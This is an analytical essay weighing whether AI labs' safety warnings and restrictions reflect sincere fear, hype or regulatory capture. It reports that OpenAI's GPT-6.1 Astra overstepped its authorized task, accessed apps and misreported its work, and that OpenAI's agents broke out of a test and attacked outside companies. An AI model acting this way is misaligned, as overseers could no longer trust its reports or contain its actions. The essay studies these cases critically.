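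The safeguards also make Fable 5 a worse product. Anthropic estimated that they affect less than 5% of sessions, but customers in biology and chemistry notice them more, because most requests about those subjects go to the weaker model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other computer tasks, the safeguards interrupted about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, and it scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. A company interested only in selling a powerful model would try to avoid such interruptions.

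Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the cynic's question of why Anthropic would release Fable 5 if Mythos was so dangerous, given that people can find ways around safeguards. The release counts against the claim that no safeguard could make such a model acceptable. But Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs. A condition stated in advance is better evidence than an explanation given afterward, although Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards had to work and decided for itself whether they were ready.

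Even a sincere fear of hackers would tell us little about whether Anthropic holds the superweapon view. Someone who thinks AI resembles electricity can still believe that a particular model would help criminals break into banks. The system card rated the risk of catastrophe as low for each of the other dangers it covered. The Glasswing announcement argued that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI, which sounds closer to the superweapon view. But an American lab would have a commercial reason to write this whatever it believed.

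### Limits on building rival models

Fable 5 also came with a restriction that either danger or commercial interest could explain almost perfectly. If a user asked for help building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Unlike the other safeguards, these were invisible to the user. In the original system card, Anthropic gave as its reason that recent models could speed up their own development. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card at length.

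The danger explanation is that Anthropic didn't want to help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. It had raised this concern in a February risk report, although it was unsure how serious the risk was. The commercial explanation is that Anthropic didn't want to help its competitors. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The system card's section on the model's welfare also discusses the initial version of what it calls "competitive use safeguards". This name may be weak evidence that some people at Anthropic saw the restriction as commercial, since whoever wrote a section on welfare was probably not thinking about how the label would sound. But the name might also just refer to the existing rule in the terms of service.

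Hiding the restriction could have served either purpose. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users probing it for weaknesses, while the company could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner. But hiding the restriction would also have kept affected customers from switching to another company's model, because they wouldn't have known they were getting worse answers. Anthropic did disclose the practice, though only in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and a company intent on secret sabotage would have omitted that paragraph.

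The policy drew fierce criticism. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Anthropic apologized within about two days and made the safeguard visible, but it kept the restriction. It now sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

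The quick retreat suggests that Anthropic cared more about its customers' trust than about hiding the limits. It reveals little about how much Anthropic feared helping its competitors, since the company could still refuse to help them. The restriction is cheap to maintain. Anthropic estimated that the original version would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If revenue were proportional to traffic, a lab with annual sales of $50 billion would lose about $15 million a year. Even a slight commercial advantage over competitors would be worth that much.

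Howard criticized Anthropic for continuing to use the model for its own research, but that use is consistent with both explanations. A lab that thinks it is more careful than its competitors would want to slow them down and not itself, as would a lab that wants to make more money than they do. Whether Anthropic would offer full access to any developer that passes an outside safety audit would distinguish the two motives better. A lab worried about developers without adequate safeguards could make that offer, but one protecting its lead would refuse, because a competitor with excellent safeguards takes just as many customers.

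Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety justifications, and calls the fact that its policies also suit its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If so, asking which motive is real may be a mistake, because the same people could hold both. An observer can still ask what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted. The safeguards that interrupt paying biologists provide a little evidence about this, but the limits on building rival models provide none.

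### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in tests the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized task and at accurately reporting what it had done.

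Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI fairly little. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a lab earns $4 billion a month and a new version would raise that by 3%, waiting six weeks for a better one costs $180 million. The loss would be larger if some customers switched permanently to a competitor or if retraining the model were expensive.

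Commercial caution could explain the decision too. Businesses would stop trusting a model with their files if it opened apps without permission and then misreported what it did, and some might sue. Suppose a lab that fears losing control of AI would shelve such a model 80% of the time, and a lab that only wants satisfied customers would shelve it 50% of the time. An observer who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the lab was the first kind would raise that to 41% after seeing it shelve the model.

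Knowing how far the model fell short would help separate these motives. Any company would hold back a program that regularly deleted its customers' files. But if the model was much more useful than the previous version and only slightly less honest, a company that cared only about sales would be tempted to release it. Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a narrow failure. If that was accurate, shelving the model is better evidence of concern than shelving a plainly unsellable one would be. But "didn't quite" may be a polite way to describe a bad failure.

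OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal reported it. A lab that wanted to advertise its caution would normally have announced the decision itself, while a company has reason to keep quiet about either a frightening model or a failed one. Suppose an observer initially gives a 40% chance to real fear, 40% to product quality and 20% to publicity. Suppose also that the chance of outsiders first hearing of the decision from a newspaper is 50% under each of the first two explanations and 10% under the third. Learning of it from the press then lowers the probability of publicity to about 5% and raises each of the others to about 48%. Jain spoke to the Journal on the record, so OpenAI had at least some influence over the story, and an observer should not treat the report as a pure leak.

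When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, called a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company that warns that its model may be too good at hacking is also telling customers that the model is very capable. Few customers want a model that deceives them, so the reason OpenAI gave in September is more credible than the one it gave in August. Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos Preview also flattered the product, which makes it less credible.

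### Details that separate the explanations

An observer who hears that a lab is withholding something should first find out what it is. Labs almost always keep the recipe for a model secret, even when they sell the model. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did so with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because this kind of secrecy is so common, it provides very little evidence of what a lab believes about AI.

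Secrecy about information that is dangerous but has little commercial value seems to be better evidence of fear, unless the secrecy is routine. Anthropic withheld the details of software flaws until someone had fixed them, although publishing them at once would have been excellent advertising. But security researchers have followed this practice for decades, whatever they think about AI, so routine explains Anthropic's secrecy about as well as fear does.

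Anthropic's own use of the model is more revealing. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced that it would not sell the model. They had first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems, which Anthropic had not done for any earlier model. Using the model internally but not selling it makes sense if the danger comes from hackers, since employees are unlikely to use it to attack banks. It also makes sense for a company with a product to protect, or for one that holds the superweapon view and wants to build the next model before anyone else. A lab that feared the model itself would have had reason to restrict its own researchers' access for longer than a day.

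Such a restriction would slow the lab's work on its next model and do little to protect intellectual property. Suppose a lab that fears its model would stop using it for research with probability 0.4, and a lab that is only protecting a product would do so with probability 0.05. The ratio is 8, so seeing the restriction would raise an initial 30% estimate that the lab fears its model to 77%. In August OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. This is a partial example, and it would be a stronger one if outsiders knew how much research had stopped and for how long. Jain said in September that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for its users. If OpenAI's researchers also stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra, they gave up a tool without customers noticing, which would be much harder to explain as ordinary quality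 control.

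## Warnings of danger: belief, fundraising or regulatory capture

Withholding a model costs a lab at least some sales, but warning that AI could kill everyone costs it nothing directly. Cynics have suggested two ways a lab might profit from such warnings. The first is hype, in which warnings of danger make a model seem powerful. A customer who hears that a model might take over the internet may conclude that it can handle routine work such as invoices, and an investor may conclude that its maker is worth a fortune. The second is regulatory capture, in which the warnings justify rules that shut out competitors. Alexander rejects both explanations and also mentions a third, that talk of extinction distracts people from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use.

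Critics often conflate the hype and regulatory capture explanations. But hype has to persuade buyers and regulatory capture has to persuade lawmakers, so evidence against one explanation may not count against the other.

### Rules that suit the regulated

The capture account draws on *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, fixed prices, restrictions on substitute products, and control over who may enter the market. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had never allowed a new major airline to start. Such rules survive because a few companies each gain a lot from them, while millions of customers each lose too little to organize against them.

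Safety rules can limit entry to a market if complying has a fixed cost. Suppose every AI developer must spend $20 million a year on testing. (The figures in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.) Testing would then take 0.04% of revenue for a lab with $50 billion in annual sales, but 40% for a startup with $50 million. The large lab gains if the rule keeps out competitors that would have taken more than $20 million a year of its profit.

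In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules get public support. Baptists wanted liquor stores to close on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same law because they could sell liquor while the stores were closed. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who accepted it.

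Yandle was explaining why laws pass, and his Baptists were sincere. An AI lab can be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing its own warnings while standing to profit from the rules it supports. Evidence that a lab would profit from a rule is therefore a confound, but it doesn't show that the lab's warnings are false or that its leaders disbelieve them.

### What each account predicts

| | Hype | Capture | Sincere worry |
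|---|---|---|---|
| When warnings come | Before a funding round or share sale | When lawmakers are ready to write rules | After new evidence of danger |
| Main audience | Investors, customers and recruits | Lawmakers and regulators | Whoever can reduce the danger |
| Preferred rules | Vague or distant ones | Rules that cost small rivals most and block stricter state laws and lawsuits | Rules that bind the most capable labs, including the one proposing them |

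A warning's timing is weak evidence that a lab is hyping its product, because labs raise money so often. If a lab is raising money in nine months out of twelve, a warning issued at a random moment has a 75% chance of coinciding with a funding round. Even if a lab that was hyping its product issued warnings only while raising money, the coincidence would favor hype by a likelihood ratio of just 1/0.75, or about 1.3.

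The details of the rules a lab supports are more informative than a general call for regulation. A lab that wants protection from competitors and a lab that fears catastrophe may both ask for "regulation", but they should disagree about exemptions, lawsuits and who can stop a training run.

### The calls of 2026

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) explains that outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed.

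On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of competing labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools were for a slowdown that might become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so the signers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They gave up little by doing so, and OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

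Amodei went further on September 12 with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each lab, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours. Their agreement is weak evidence of worry, since any lab gains when its competitors slow down.

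On November 30 he published the sequel that proposed the 60- to 90-day waiting period. Parekh reports that its principles for legislation would also let government stop a training run if it judged a model too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. He thinks this comes close to a license to train.

The timing fits several explanations. Amodei gave two reasons for his September call: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked outside companies. OpenAI disclosed that incident on July 21. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He then said that labs might have to pace development. His response is consistent with a sincere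 change of mind. A company trying to advertise its AI would probably have chosen an example that reflected less badly on it.

But the September essay also came ten weeks before Anthropic went public. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) dates the share sale to November 19. The second essay followed 11 days later, after Anthropic had raised the money, and the hype account explains that timing less well. A high share price still mattered, though, because employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait months to sell their shares. The second essay appeared four weeks after an election in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, when new AI laws had become more likely. That timing fits both regulatory capture and worry, since worried people also prefer to make proposals when someone may act on them.

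Companies' messages to investors are some evidence against the view that warnings of extinction are hype meant to raise money. If such warnings helped sell shares, a company would put them in its sales pitch. Anthropic's registration statement mentioned existential risk only briefly, and Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In September 2024, Altman published an essay about AI's wonderful future that did not mention extinction, and within weeks OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round. Investors evidently want to hear that AI will be powerful, but a company can tell them that without warning of extinction.

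A reputation for taking danger seriously has commercial value even if customers and investors ignore it, because it helps attract skilled researchers, who are scarce. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

### Whom the rules would bind

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would cost Anthropic | Small developers |
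|---|---|---|---|
| June: outside testing | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Testing costs and possibly a blocked release | Exempt below the threshold |
| July: employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nothing directly | No rules to exempt them from |
| September: evaluators inside labs | Anthropic immediately, other frontier labs if governments require it | Some secrecy | Not covered |
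| September: coordinated pacing | Frontier labs in democracies, later those elsewhere | Slower progress, but only if others slow down too | Not covered |
| November: waiting periods and power to stop training | Frontier labs, even for models they never release | Slower research and possibly a lost training run | Not covered unless their models reach the frontier |

Most of these proposals would place the heaviest burden on the labs that made or endorsed them, which is hard to explain under the simplest account of regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

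Anthropic's position on state laws and lawsuits fits the regulatory capture explanation even less well. A company that wanted protection would ask Congress for one mild law that overrode stricter state laws (preemption) and shielded companies that complied from lawsuits. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. By November, Amodei wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He also said that complying with AI laws should not protect companies from liability.

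Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that a company's main motive is hype, 30% that it is capture and 50% that it is worry. The observer thinks the company would take these positions with probability 0.3 if its motive were hype, 0.1 if it were capture and 0.5 if it were worry. After seeing the company take them, the observer should lower the probability of capture from 30% to 9% and of hype from 20% to 18%, and raise that of worry from 50% to 74%. An observer who combined hype and capture into a single "cynical" explanation would miss how much more the probability of capture fell. These positions are still cheap talk until Anthropic has to choose between a bill with a liability shield and no bill at all.

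Other requests fit regulatory capture much better. Mowshowitz lists three bills on chip exports that Amodei supports. They would weaken Chinese competitors at almost no cost to Anthropic. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open-weights models. In a statement, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on them but called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would protect its products from imitators. Either the superweapon view or a wish to protect its products would explain these requests, as either would explain Amodei's remarks at Davos about selling chips to China.

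A rule could also disadvantage open models without mentioning them. For example, it might require developers to be able to recall a dangerous model. A company that sells access to its model can do this by ending access, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule would therefore favor closed labs, whatever its author intended.

### A slowdown that saves money

Checking whether a rule binds its proposer does not catch every selfish motive, because competitors can use the government to restrain one another. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion on a new generation of models every four months, or $30 billion a year. If a law makes each generation take five months, each lab spends $24 billion a year and neither falls behind the other. The law binds both labs and exempts every startup, yet it saves each lab $6 billion a year.

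Albergotti (2026) takes this commercial view in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, writing that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. American law normally stops competitors from agreeing to restrict production, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs asked for, but the House was preparing to vote instead on who should pay for the electricity grid.

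Even so, a slowdown is an odd goal for a leader that only wants to make money. It gives followers more time to copy the leader's models and delays the products the leader hopes will earn it trillions. A lab that was falling behind would gain more from a slowdown. Anthropic led the race in September, so the profit motive fits the companies that agreed with Amodei better than it fits Amodei himself.

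In September Amodei considered slowing AI development by either limiting the computing power that labs use for research into new capabilities or blocking models that became too capable for their safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second option. That option would let labs that are better at safety move faster, whereas equal limits on computing power would slow every lab. Rewarding safety this way makes sense if the danger is real. It would also favor companies with large safety staffs, such as Anthropic.

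Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Parekh observes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. An unenforceable proposal would not exclude competitors, so regulatory capture explains it poorly. It fits the hype account, because it lets a company sound powerful and responsible without giving anything up. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, which was presumably a sacrifice.

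### David Sacks and the startups

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that hurt startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack perplexing. The Decoder connects the attack to the company's support for SB 53, California's AI transparency law.

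SB 53 is a poor example of capture by exclusion. Its main duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small startups are exempt. According to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them in practice. They may be right, since investors could ask a growing company to prepare for the rules early, and a large customer could demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

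Sacks made a more specific objection in October 2026, to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, and Sacks argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

In support of Sacks, a fixed computing threshold that covers only a few giants today may become a barrier to entry as computing gets cheaper. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, so 10²⁵ calculations would take about 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same work will cost $3.5 million four years later, which many startups could afford. But lawmakers could easily fix this problem by raising the threshold over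 time or adding a revenue test like California's. If Anthropic accepted such an amendment, that would be good evidence against capture, while fighting it would support Sacks.

The accusation also comes from an interested party. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting much of the recent criticism of AI warnings. If an investor in startups would allege capture with probability 0.9 when it was happening and 0.7 when it wasn't, his allegation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Vice President JD Vance had hinted at the same accusation in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, which discloses that its author's fiancé works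 at Anthropic.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that the labs were the frontier and should "stop pretending" they needed permission. His reply also suggests testing the labs' warnings by whether they slow down voluntarily. A worried lab might still not stop alone because it fears losing ground to competitors. But a company that wants to exclude rivals gains little from voluntary restraint, so any restraint it shows is evidence against regulatory capture as its motive.

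Anthropic has given a little evidence that it believes its warnings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. During the delay, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems. It also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. A company only protecting its intellectual property might also have wanted those problems fixed, but it could probably have fixed many of them without postponing the model.

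Some people who worry about AI danger find the 14-day delay almost insulting. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the change to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might reach a dangerous level of capability. At 14 days each, the delays would total 84 days. Investors did not seem alarmed by them, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% that morning, although one day's price can move for many reasons.

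### What the companies spend on politics

Political spending is better evidence than an essay because the money can't be recovered. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Worry about AI and an attempt at regulatory capture both explain the donation better than hype does, since a company that wanted publicity could have bought advertisements. However, the sum was small for a company of Anthropic's size.

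Leading the Future, on the other side, is a network of political groups that opposes most state regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fifteen months later, Brockman and Altman signed the essay that called for limits on superintelligence. Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, and the security incidents of 2026 may have changed his mind. But someone who read only the essay would be misled about which rules he had paid to support.

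Companies also reveal their preferences in how they respond to bills. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe with models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill spared small developers, and it might have suited a large lab that wanted to look responsible. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it and then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

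OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture regulators through fear, because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier. OpenAI looks more like a company that supports regulation in general but opposes specific bills. That counts against the capture explanation, but it also counts against the sincerity of the company's warnings. A lab that feared catastrophe might still have objected to the bill's details, but it would be expected to offer a workable alternative.

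### The cynical case

The strongest version of the cynical case does not require anyone to have invented the danger. Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales in history when its chief executive announced that AI might soon be able to take over the internet. Trent notes that the announcement came days after a researcher's dramatic resignation and a company report on misuse of Claude. In his view, Anthropic already has a marketing department "called 'existential risk'". The warnings promoted Anthropic's models to customers as extraordinary and promoted the company to researchers as the responsible place to build them.

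The remedies also suited Anthropic. It had already agreed to admit evaluators and could tolerate the 14-day wait. Its competitors would have to catch up with its safety procedures. Chip controls would hold back its Chinese rivals, and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its imitators. If labs slowed down together, they could spend less on the race without losing their positions. Even the pledge to admit evaluators committed it to little. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because government can impose serious penalties, which voluntary monitors cannot.

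Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. The sale is weak evidence against that concern, because a worried founder who thinks his lab makes the race safer needs money to stay in it. If such a founder would go ahead with the sale 85% of the time, and a cynical one 99% of the time, the sale would lower an initial 50% estimate that Amodei is worried to only 46%.

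If companies warn of danger only to win regulation that protects them, the plan has worked badly in Washington. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the September warnings as running into political intransigence. Saunders reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, responded by placing responsibility for safety on the companies themselves. This failure doesn't rule out that motive, but a company seeking only protection would probably have tried something else after years of warnings.

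### Alexander's three arguments

In October Alexander made three arguments against the cynics. The first was that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

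Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, and academics also benefit when governments fund safety research. Alexander presents Geoffrey Hinton as an unaffiliated expert, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, whom Alexander also cites, is a better example, an academic who now campaigns about the danger.

The survey shows that people with no company to promote can hold these fears. It does not show that a particular chief executive holds them, but it gives observers a sensible starting point. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that a lab's chief executive privately puts the risk at 10% or more. He would issue a public warning with probability 0.9 if he held that view and 0.6 if he didn't. His warning then raises their estimate only to 60%, and most of that confidence comes from the survey.

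Alexander's second argument is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. His main evidence is a 62-page record of a conversation on October 27, 2013, in which Amodei discussed strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were concerned about AI. Few people outside a small community took the subject seriously then. OpenAI did not exist and Amodei did not work in the technology industry, so he had nothing to sell.

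Few people would spend that long debating a danger they thought imaginary, though joining a debate doesn't prove agreement with the other side. Suppose a believer were 20 times as likely as a nonbeliever to take part. An observer who started at 30% would then be about 90% sure that Amodei was worried in 2013.

A later interview is more relevant to the calls of 2026. In July 2017, Amodei was working at OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit without shareholders. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. So he was recommending roughly the same remedy nine years before doing so could have helped a share sale.

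The record is weaker for some of Amodei's competitors. In February 2015, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI announced its founding ten months later, but by May he was already proposing an AI project to Elon Musk, who was known to fear the technology. The post is decent evidence that Altman believed what he wrote, but he had a use for the argument much sooner than Amodei did.

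Even if people were sincere early on, their motives may be different now. People change their minds, especially when they come to have billions of dollars at stake. If 80% of the people who were worried in 2013 still are, and 40% of the others have since become worried, the observer's 90% confidence that someone was worried in 2013 becomes 76% confidence that they are worried today. People can also keep a belief but talk about it for different reasons. A surgeon who entered medicine to help people may still believe in the operations she recommends, but recommend them more often because they pay well.

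Someone who thought superintelligence was impossible would be unlikely to start a lab to build it, while someone who feared it might start one to keep it out of worse hands. We should therefore expect many lab founders to have warned about AI early, even without a conspiracy. But most people who feared AI in 2013 did not found labs, and those who did are not a random sample. Suppose 20 of every 100 worried people were unusually ambitious, and the ambitious ones were ten times as likely to found a lab. Then 71% of the worried founders would be unusually ambitious. Their fear could be real, and we could still have reason to distrust their judgment about who should control AI.

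The third argument, that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb", has some merit. Warning that your product could kill everyone invites lawsuits, protests and strict laws, and it may frighten away employees. In June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models after learning of a way around their safeguards. Stratechery quotes the company's statement that it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow, which would have been easier to argue if the company had no record of warning about danger.

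Most large technology companies have also chosen the opposite strategy. Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Jensen Huang have all dismissed fears of AI takeover at some point, and Nvidia has gained more from the AI boom than almost any other company. If predictions of doom were a reliable way to sell AI, these companies would probably have noticed. But the best strategy may differ between companies. A chipmaker has to worry about export bans, whereas a young lab competing with Google for researchers may gain from sounding as though it alone understands the stakes. A company might also promote itself with warnings even if this is a bad strategy, and without anyone planning it. For example, a press team may notice that frightening announcements attract attention and write more of them.

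Alexander's arguments are strong against the claim that the companies made up the danger, but much weaker against the claim that companies choose when to warn, how loudly, and which remedy to recommend with their own interests in mind.

### When the belief suits the business

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, considers Anthropic's beliefs about safety both sincere and excellent for business. In June he applied this view to policies besides the limits on building rival models. Anthropic had started keeping all Fable users' data for 30 days, including data it had promised business customers it would not keep. It said it needed the data to catch people evading its safeguards. Thompson noted that the data would also be extremely valuable for training, although Anthropic said it would not use it that way. He also predicted that the company would restrict outside developers'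 access to its models in the name of safety, while selling more of its own software to their customers.

*Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) extends the argument to the September essay. Thompson believes concern about safety motivated Amodei's call, and he observes that slower progress would also solve several problems for the labs. He calls these problems overhangs, gaps opened by the rapid improvement of models. For example, a lab whose customers can't keep up with each new model could use a slower year to build better products around the models it already has. Thompson finds a commercial benefit both in the data policy, where Anthropic claimed safety as a reason to do more, and in the September call, where it claimed safety as a reason to do less.

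It is hard to distinguish this position from the others by conduct alone, because a lab that cares about either safety or profit will take an action that serves both. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes a similar point about two plans for building powerful AI. One is openly domineering. Under the other, which Alexander wants to leave room for, responsible companies would get as far ahead as possible and then use their lead for safety. Buterin finds the plans completely different in tone but says they are functionally "basically the exact same thing".

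Observers might instead count how often a lab's safety judgments suit its business. Suppose they list eight decisions that the company justified by safety, and all eight were good for business. If safety and profit were unrelated, and each decision had an even chance of suiting the business, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. But safety and profit often coincide for innocent reasons, since customers also dislike models that lie or leak secrets. If an honest safety judgment suits the business 80% of the time, the chance of eight in a row is 17%, which is not very suspicious. Critics also tend to choose the cases that suited the company. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

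Decisions in which safety costs money are more useful evidence of a lab's beliefs, but only if the lab recognizes the conflict. People who are paid to believe that their company makes AI safer may honestly overlook the cases in which it doesn't. They will then make few sacrifices, and their conduct will look like a cynic's even though they believe what they say.

Anthropic may face a clear conflict between profit and security in January, when its postponed training is due to start. Amodei has promised a longer delay if the company is not satisfied with its security by then. If competitors are releasing stronger models then, a company that cared only about profit would declare itself satisfied. Thompson's position is compatible with either decision, because it does not specify how much profit Anthropic would give up for its beliefs.

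## Governments: agency turf and organizational routines

A lab's chief executive can usually decide what the lab does, so observers can treat the lab's conduct as a guide to what a few people expect from AI. A government's conduct may come from several agencies whose officials have very different expectations, so the state may have no single belief to infer.

Suppose one department thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will become a superweapon, and it wants 90 days to inspect each new model before release. Another department sees no chance of this and wants no inspection. They settle on 45 days. An observer who treats the government as one person may conclude that it considers a superweapon about as likely as not, which nobody in the government believes. (The figures in this section's examples are invented.)

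### Three models of a government

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison described three ways to explain what a government does. In the unitary actor model, the observer treats the government as one person pursuing a goal and infers that goal from the action. In the organizational process model, large organizations produce the action by following standard procedures, which leaders can interrupt but can't redesign for every occasion. In the bureaucratic politics model, officials with different jobs bargain, and the outcome may be a compromise none of them wanted.

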